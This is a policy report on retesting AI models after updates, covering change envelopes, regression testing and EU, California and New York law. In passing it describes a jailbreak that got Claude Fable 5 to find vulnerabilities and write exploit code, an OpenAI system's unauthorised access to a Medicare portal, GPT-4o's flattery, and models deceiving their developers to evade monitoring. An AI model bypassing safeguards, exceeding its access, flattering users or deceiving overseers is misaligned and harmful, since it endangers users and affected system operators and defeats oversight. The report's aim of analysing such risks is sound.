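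Suppose the developer behind the pharmacy chain's assistant retrains its model to give shorter answers. On 3,000 test requests, the new version chooses a different outcome for 120, so D is 4%. In 90 of these, customers asked simple questions that the old version referred to a pharmacist and the new version answers correctly. In the other 30, customers asked about a risky combination of medicines, and the new version tries to answer itself instead of sending them to a pharmacist as the old one did.

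The 90 changes are improvements and the 30 are a serious fault, but both groups raise D. Abbas and colleagues write that a value above zero is not itself a failure, because an update may change outcomes for the better. The statistic is useful because it reduces the number of requests someone has to inspect from 3,000 to 120.

A low D does not by itself show that an update is safe either. If both versions answer the same 30 risky questions, those requests add nothing to D. D also does not measure changes in the content of answers when both versions respond, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well. They suggest testing each update on a fixed set of requests, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that reflects new kinds of use.

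A model's average score can stay almost the same while its results on individual questions change a lot. Reynolds analyses a public dataset in which researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average score was less than 1 percentage point, but the median change per question, ignoring direction, was nearly 7 points. The experiment changed the prompts, not the models, but gains and losses can also cancel out after an update, as they did in GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions in 2023.

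### Which evidence the developer can keep

Reynolds treats a safety argument as a chain of separate claims. Each claim covers a particular object (such as one version of a model), a set of cases, the conditions of use, an outcome and a period. An update requires rechecking only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes.

His main example is an imaginary law firm in Ontario that uses an AI application to draft research memos, which lawyers review. In his invented results, 38 of 200 drafts about termination clauses had a substantive defect, but only one still did after review. The firm had decided to accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review, and these results put the upper bound on that rate at 2.35%. For requests about reasonable notice, 18 of 200 memos were still defective after review, so the firm could not rely on the application for those requests.

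If the provider updates the model, the firm can keep its rules for choosing test requests, its lists of the court decisions each memo should cite, and its scoring method. It needs new drafts, because the old ones came from a different model.

An update can weaken the evidence about parts of the system that it did not change, including the evidence that the lawyers catch nearly every defect. Suppose the old model's typical mistake was to invent a court decision, which a lawyer can discover by looking it up. If the new model tends to leave out an important decision instead, a lawyer following the same instructions may see nothing wrong. Reynolds describes this problem for two different systems, and it applies equally to two versions of one system.

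By this standard, because the weights had changed, OpenAI should have run at least a small test before applying GPT-5.5's self-improvement rating to GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. The old conclusion can carry over if the new model is broadly less capable than a model the developer judged safe without safeguards. It can also carry over if the new model is about as capable as one that needed safeguards and will have similar ones.

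This works only if the benchmarks can still show an improvement and the testers use consistent prompts and tell refusals apart from inability. It can miss a gain in one dangerous skill when general scores stay the same. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm. If the model has those skills, the developer can simulate large parts of an attack from start to finish.

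Reynolds's paper is conceptual, and he has not tested how much work his method saves. The method also depends on knowing what changed. A customer whose provider won't explain an update can't tell which claims to reopen. Reynolds concludes that such a customer should rely on the model for fewer purposes or only under certain conditions.

### Declaring in advance where behaviour may change

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to check that an update has not affected things it was supposed to leave alone. They call the region where a developer allows behaviour to change a declared change envelope. The method works as follows:

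1. Before training, the developer defines the envelope, for example "medical questions". It can use a fixed rule, a written description that a fixed AI model applies, or a score with a fixed cut-off.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, so that it can't redraw the boundary later to fit the results.
3. The developer trains the update.
4. An auditor gives the old and new versions the same requests from ordinary use and sets aside those inside the envelope. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers.
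5. The auditor counts how often the two versions make different decisions on the remaining requests. Usama and Qadir call this rate leakage.
6. The auditor keeps sampling until the upper bound on leakage falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%, or gives up.

An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable can easily be misled. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, an ordinary 95% bound, recalculated every five samples, wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was at the limit. They use a sequential test instead, which gives an update whose true leakage is above the limit at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the auditor checks. An update with no leakage would pass a 2% limit after 451 samples, or after 172 with a version of the test designed for a single limit.

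The experiments tested the method on six open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test requests came from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven domains. The main updates trained a model on 2,000 medical questions, 2,000 legal questions, or 2,000 news articles with a new rule that science and technology stories counted as business.

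Ordinary fine-tuning changed many answers it was not meant to change. The medical update to Qwen changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Only about a third of the changed answers were to medical questions, because most of the test questions were not medical. Accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, so an average score would have looked fine, even though 7.7% of the answers to those questions had switched between right and wrong.

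In the news update, for instance, "business" was always option C in the training examples, so the models partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80% of the answers that changed outside the envelope changed to C.

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage with a technique they call anchoring. During training, they also gave the model ordinary questions without answers, and penalised it for moving away from the old version's probabilities:

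total loss = task loss + β × KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows leakage with β = 1.

| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
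| News rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary updates in the table passed a 5% limit. With a suitable β, an anchored version of each passed after 200 to 1,750 samples, and all six passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on held-out questions. Anchoring kept the large intended changes but reduced Qwen's small medical gain. Other remedies, such as training more gently or mixing the new weights with the old, either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change.

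The results are also relevant to The Future Society's tiers, because an update's stated purpose barely helped to predict which other answers would change. Predictions based on the stated scope or on similarity to the training data scored between 0.42 and 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5.

The guarantee can also cover a series of updates. The total change outside all the declared envelopes is at most the sum of the individual updates' leakages. After four ordinary updates, 41.1% of all test questions were outside the envelopes and got a different answer from Llama than from the original model. With anchoring, the figure was 5.8%. But if each update is allowed 5%, the limit reaches 100% after twenty updates and no longer guarantees anything. A developer who updates weekly would reach that point in about five months.

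The method works much less well for conversation. When the researchers ran the unchanged models on 2,000 open-ended prompts with a different batch size (the number of requests processed together), an AI judge found that the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's had changed, because tiny numerical differences had grown over a long answer. No update could pass a 5% or 10% limit when answers vary that much without one.

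Even for multiple-choice questions, a low overall rate can hide a fault concentrated in one group of questions. One anchored update taught Qwen and Llama 400 false facts. Its overall leak rate was only 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama, but it changed about 90% of the answers to a group of closely related questions. Usama and Qadir advise declaring important groups separately and testing each one.

A 5% limit is also very loose for safety. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests outside the envelope, an update could raise this to 6% and still pass, so a certificate would not replace the refusal tests described above. The method also counts improvements outside the envelope as leakage, and a certificate gives no evidence that the changes inside the envelope are good. The method seems most useful for models that sort, rate or choose, such as one that screens job applications, and least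 useful for a general chatbot.

### How medical devices handle planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical devices specify future changes in a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

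An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020. The software helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. A plan for software like this might let the maker retrain it on images from more hospitals, as long as cardiologists rated the resulting scans at least as highly as before. It would not let the maker offer the software for liver scans.

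The comparison works well for an AI product with one clear purpose. The pharmacy chain could list the changes it expected to make to its assistant, such as adding new medicines, and commit to tests for each. Pharmacists could judge its answers, much as cardiologists judge a scan.

This approach works less well for the general model underneath. Caption Guidance has one intended use, but people use ChatGPT for almost anything, so any particular planned change would cover very little of what the model does. Usama and Qadir's results suggest that many unintended changes would occur in the other uses. A plan that tested only the intended improvement would have missed the GPT-4o problem, since OpenAI would not have listed flattery as a planned change.

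The two systems also differ in who checks the plan. The FDA can reject a device maker's plan if its tests are too weak. A published hash proves only that the developer did not change the envelope afterwards. The developer could still have made the envelope far too wide from the start, and an envelope that included every possible request would have no leakage. Usama and Qadir therefore want developers to report how much of the model's ordinary use the envelope covers, but someone independent would still have to judge whether that coverage was reasonable.

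### One update from first test to rollback

The pharmacy example shows how these methods fit together. The developer wants to release the version that gives shorter answers, and it ships updates every week. The numbers here are invented, and a riskier update would need stricter ones.

1. **Record the change.** The developer notes that it has changed the weights but not the prompt, filters or tools. It declares that only the length of answers should change. Whether the assistant answers a question or sends the customer to a pharmacist should stay the same. It also keeps the old version ready to use.
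2. **Run the regression test.** Both versions answer the same fixed set of requests and a fresh set, and so does the last fully tested version if it is a different one. Staff inspect the 120 requests that the new version handles differently and find the 30 about risky combinations of medicines. The developer retrains the model to correct the fault and repeats the test, this time adding new questions about combinations so that it doesn't merely check the 30 it has just fixed.
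3. **Compare dangerous capabilities.** The developer runs short tests in biology and hacking. If the scores are no higher than those of the last fully tested version, it keeps the old conclusions about severe risks. If they are clearly higher, it stops and carries out a fuller evaluation.
4. **Run the new version in the background.** For a few days, the new version answers copies of real questions, but customers see only the old version's answers. Reynolds calls this a shadow phase. Pharmacists grade a sample without knowing which version wrote each answer.
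5. **Release it to a few customers.** The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a day, and the developer gives the new version 1% of them for a week. That comes to 14,000 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would occur about 14 times, but one that affects one in 100,000 would probably not occur at all.
6. **Expand in stages.** The developer moves to 10% of conversations and then to all of them, and continues to have pharmacists check samples.

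A limited release is useful for finding unexpected faults, but it exposes real people to them. Reynolds warns against using it in place of earlier tests when the consequences could be serious. A developer could reasonably use one to find out whether customers dislike short answers, but should test whether the assistant recommends fatal doses before any customer uses it.

The developer should decide before the release which problems would make it restore the old version. One confirmed case of dangerous advice might be enough, or a doubling of the rate at which pharmacists correct the assistant. If the developer waits until a problem appears, it may be tempted to explain the problem away, especially if customers like the new version.

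Rolling back an update can take time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, so a developer that expects to need a rollback should keep the old version running until it is satisfied with the new one. When rolling back, the developer also has to restore any prompt, filters or tools it changed, because the earlier tests covered the whole configuration.

Rollback is sometimes the wrong response. If the update also fixed a flaw that could let attackers read customers' prescription records, restoring the old version would bring the flaw back. The developer might do better to keep the new version and temporarily send every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. In either case, customers have already received the bad advice, so the developer has to search the logs for them and help the pharmacy contact them. It can then add their questions to the fixed set of tests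 for the next update.

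## What does the law require when a released model changes or causes harm?

The European Union, California and New York require the largest developers of general-purpose AI models to assess severe risks, file or publish documents about them, and report serious incidents. No law yet gives a regulator the job of approving planned changes to these models, or the plans that permit them, as the FDA does for medical devices.

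| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute that brings in the main duties | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
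| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to order a withdrawal | Yes | No | No |

### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

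The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company can meet its duties under the Act in other ways, and signing the Code does not conclusively prove that it has met them. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

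Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

Under the Act, developers have a grace period until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to shut it down in January 2027, so it could be gone seven months before these duties apply to it. Updating a model would apparently not end the grace period, because the Commission treats a model that its original developer trains further as the same model.

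### When an update needs a new assessment in the EU

The Code requires two levels of testing. Developers run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, which they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. These points can depend on time, training compute, the number of people with access, the computation used per answer, or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the developer has to examine the model more closely.

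The other level is a full assessment, which a developer completes before first putting the model on the market and repeats under certain conditions. The developer records the results in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must list the versions on the market, include the system prompt, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also state foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and outline how the developer expects to improve the model over the next six months. This looks a little like a device maker's change plan, but the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on the market.

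A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for safety "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

- further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer, if they materially change what the model can or tends to do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products;
- a serious incident or a near miss, even one involving a similar model;
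- better evaluation methods, or other developments that make the old tests unreliable.

The last example can apply even to a model that has not changed. If outsiders showed that a new harness made an old model far better at hacking, the developer might have to revisit its conclusions.

If a deliberate change meets the test, the developer must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing it. This is stricter than the companies' own plans. Under Anthropic's schedule, an update can go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report, and OpenAI published its addendum on the October 2025 GPT-5 update 24 days after release.

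The word "materially" is the weak point, because a developer that barely tests an update has few grounds to believe that anything important has changed. The trigger-point tests are meant to prevent this, but they can't if the developer spaces them too widely. The AI Office can at least see and challenge the chosen triggers, because it receives the unredacted framework.

The AI Office may still read about a change after customers start using it. A developer normally has to give the office an updated report within five business days of confirming it. The developer can delay by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The public may see much less, because developers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

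### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

OpenAI's six-monthly review follows the Code's rule for a developer's most capable models, including its exceptions. One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has much less to do for those two models.

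To use the exemption for a given risk, the developer has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no difference in the model's abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

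The second condition needs some tolerance. If a developer compared two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks, the new one would score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons (0.5¹⁰). But the Code gives no number for a negligible margin, so a developer could use a noisy test to hide a real gain. The Code's instruction to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors should make that harder to justify.

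The third condition partly addresses the objection to reviewing only flagships. A cheap model that refused less reliably than Opus would not qualify if the difference materially increased the risk and the developer knew about it. But the condition covers only known differences, and the benchmarks in the second condition may measure only ability.

A reference model must normally have passed a full assessment under the Code. Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 are exempt if the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore clear a new small model by comparing it with an old one that was never fully assessed. The exemption matters less as time passes, because new flagship models are more capable than anything from early 2025.

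### Watching a model after release

The Code also requires developers to monitor what a model can do, how it behaves and what effects it has for as long as it is on the market. Suggested methods include user reports, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A developer that puts the model in its own product has to monitor it there too. This helps with chatbots, where outsiders usually can't identify the snapshot in use.

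Outsiders must do some of this monitoring. The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards lets evaluators measure ability without first having to defeat refusals. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These limits give selected testers some of the protection that Abraham and Bucknall want for researchers generally. A similarly safe model is exempt from the access rule.

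The Code covers more risks than the companies' own frameworks do. All signatories must assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. When looking for other systemic risks, they must also consider a longer list that includes risks to public mental health. An update that flattered hundreds of millions of users, as GPT-4o's did, could therefore at least come up in an assessment, though it would probably not meet the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns strategic attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour.

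### California: a report for a "substantially modified" model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies only to catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a sycophantic chatbot. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute materially, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

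A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report gives a contact method, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. A large developer, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes all this is enough. The law does not prescribe particular tests or require a score.

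SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report. This lets the company choose a sensible rule for its own products, but also lets it decide which of its updates the law covers.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, after SB 53 took effect, without a separate system card. If the Pro model used the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking and only ran them several times on each question, OpenAI could argue that it had neither deployed a new frontier model nor substantially modified one. A rule based on measured capability might have led to a different conclusion.

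The definition of a frontier model is clearer. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold applies to the total compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model becomes a frontier model even though neither round alone would reach the threshold.

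The law is less clear when a different company does the later training. On one reading, a firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it slightly has produced a frontier model, because the original compute counts. On another, the firm is responsible only for its own small contribution. The EU addresses this with its one-third rule, but California has no equivalent.

Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false or misleading statements about risk, or not following their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold, so the threat of a public court case may deter such a company more than the fine.

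SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the legislature left out several of the earlier bill's requirements, including annual third-party audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely.

### New York: a similar law with a shorter deadline

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely followed it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which amended the Act in 2026. The amended law drops the prohibition and relies mainly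 on published frameworks, transparency and incident reports, as California's does.

New York's Act differs from SB 53 in two ways that could matter after a model's release. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and that office could in time build the expertise to question a company's view that an update was minor. None of these duties apply until January 2027, so the Act had no effect on any update or incident in 2026.

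### One model, two updates, three laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU's Code and sells a model in all three places that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer first adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to trust users who say they are security professionals. The weights stay the same, but the model now answers more questions about hacking.

In the EU, a developer that changes a released model's system prompt has to decide whether the resulting change in behaviour materially undermines its case for safety. If it does, the developer has to complete a full assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the change. If it doesn't, the developer can release the change, and the copy of the system prompt in the Model Report will be out of date until the report is next updated.

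In California, a new prompt would probably not require a transparency report unless the developer's framework defines "substantial modification" broadly enough to include it. The developer would still have to keep any promise in the framework to test such changes. New York's law would probably have much the same effect from January.

The developer then trains the model further with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the original amount, and the model becomes much better at finding software flaws. Under EU law it is still the same model, but its capabilities have changed materially, so the developer has to complete the full assessment before release. In California, the developer could hardly deny that it had substantially modified the model, so it would have to publish a transparency report by the release date, with a summary of any assessment that its framework required.

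The laws therefore cover a large, deliberate improvement fairly well. It is much less clear how they apply to the prompt, although the prompt could help an attacker more than the improvement would if the model already had the necessary skills and had only been refusing to use them.

### Reporting an incident

The laws also differ in which incidents a developer has to report and how quickly.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
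|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |
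| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer to a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident, on a definition close to California's | Large developer to the state | 72 hours |

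The EU reporting periods begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. California's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. In the EU, the developer must also send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of the resolution.

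California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

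Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been hurt and no catastrophe has occurred.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government between 10 and 40 days later, on 10 September.

New York's law did not apply because it had not taken effect. California's law was in force, but access to a website does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would have had to report the access if it had led to one of the harms the law specifies, or if the model had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether either happened.

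The EU Code is the most likely of the three to have applied. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, including before release, and does not expressly require the victims to be in Europe. If this was a serious breach and the model fell under the Code, OpenAI's five-day period would have ended by 5 September at the latest. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harms such as death, damage to infrastructure and breaches of EU rights law. OpenAI could argue that accessing an Australian portal without causing such harm falls outside that definition.

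None of these rules required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, which was in the best position to secure the portal and find out whether anyone's records had been exposed. Even a report made on time would have gone to Brussels instead. The notice of 10 September doesn't show whether OpenAI met a deadline under any of these rules. Incident reports to the AI Office and to California are not normally public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

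A better rule would require a developer to promptly notify the operator of an affected system, wherever it is, as well as the regulator. It could apply to any unauthorised access, even without evidence of harm, because the developer may need the operator's help to judge how much harm was done.

### When the law enforces a company's own plan

According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" its own framework. A dispute over how to read such a framework arose within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the law. It argued that, at that level, the framework required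 safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that might deceive its developer or act against its instructions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had both. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General is not known to have made any public finding or imposed a penalty.

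OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters meant, because a model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long is less able to cause harm by itself. But OpenAI wrote the clause, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met the condition. If a company can use its own unclear wording as a defense, vague drafting protects it. A court could instead read an ambiguous promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts. SB 53 does not tell courts to do this, and a ruling would help every developer with a framework.

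A law that enforces a company's own plan also has gaps wherever the plan omits something. Suppose two developers each leave a model untested for a year while its abilities improve. The one that promised to re-test every six months has broken the law and risks a fine, even though its promise was more useful. The other, which promised to re-test when it judged a change to be significant, may have complied fully.

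SB 53 also lets developers withdraw commitments. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If a company's SB 53 framework had contained triggers like the ones Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026, the company could have removed them this way and would then have had no numerical limit to breach.

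There is still a good case for this approach. Before 2026, a developer in California could ignore its published safety plan without breaking any law written for AI. Now it can be penalized for breaking its promises or making misleading statements about its compliance. The legislature also did not have to choose tests that might be useless within a year. A statute passed in 2023 might well have set its threshold at a fourfold increase in effective compute, which would have missed small fine-tunes and better harnesses.

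The law also makes developers' frameworks easier to compare. Every large developer must cover the same subjects in its framework, including how it decides that a model is substantially modified, and must review the framework every year. A journalist or a rival can point out that one company re-tests twice a year while another promises no re-testing. Lawmakers wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) that they intended to create more transparency, and that models behind the frontier might need further legislation later. The law is a reasonable first step towards more substantive rules.

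Enforcing companies' own frameworks is only a first step. SaferAI gave these frameworks a median score of 18%, which suggests that a law enforcing them word for word would leave out much of what other safety-critical industries do. The EU's Code adds some requirements that a company cannot drop from its plan, such as a six-monthly update for its most capable models and access for outside evaluators. California could also set a minimum, such as a short set of tests on every update, and let companies decide how to go beyond it.

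### Who can take a model off the market

Under the EU's Code, a developer that can no longer show that a model's risks are acceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then reassess the risks before proceeding. The Commission can require the same steps under the AI Act. California and New York can punish a company for breaking their rules but cannot order it to withdraw a model. The US government nevertheless used an export law to force two models offline in June 2026.

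On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, its main order was that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access, "wherever located". The department threatened civil and criminal penalties.

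The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

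The letter gave no reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic had seen used to find a few minor, already known software flaws. The later *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

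Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that an unnamed official attributed the controls to Anthropic's reaction to concerns about the model, which the official said had also damaged the government's trust. The two accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak may have started the dispute and Anthropic's response may have made officials less willing to settle it informally. But the official spoke anonymously and after the event.

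Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak had exposed anything unusual. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the suspension did little to reduce what attackers could do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and one harmless example does not rule out a more serious use of the same technique.

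The legal basis was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

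Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the order's legal basis. The regulation concerns use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a user sends text and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as a "release" of it.

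The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to laboriously reconstructing source code from a finished program. The rules on disclosures to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs even though this is possible, which makes the government's argument harder, at least for foreign users inside the country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* also calls the government's authority unsettled.

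On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked for the missing evidence. They asked which technical tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it had to do to regain permission (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A fair procedure for withdrawing a model would require answers to most of these questions in advance.

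Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June withdrawing the licence requirement entirely, 18 days after it began. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

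For customers, the restored model was therefore an updated one, even though Anthropic reported no change to its weights. A company that used Fable 5 to debug software might have found the model less helpful than before. The withdrawal had already forced customers to stop work or switch to a model they might not have tested for the purpose. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether their software automatically adopted the latest model and whether a replacement needed its own review.

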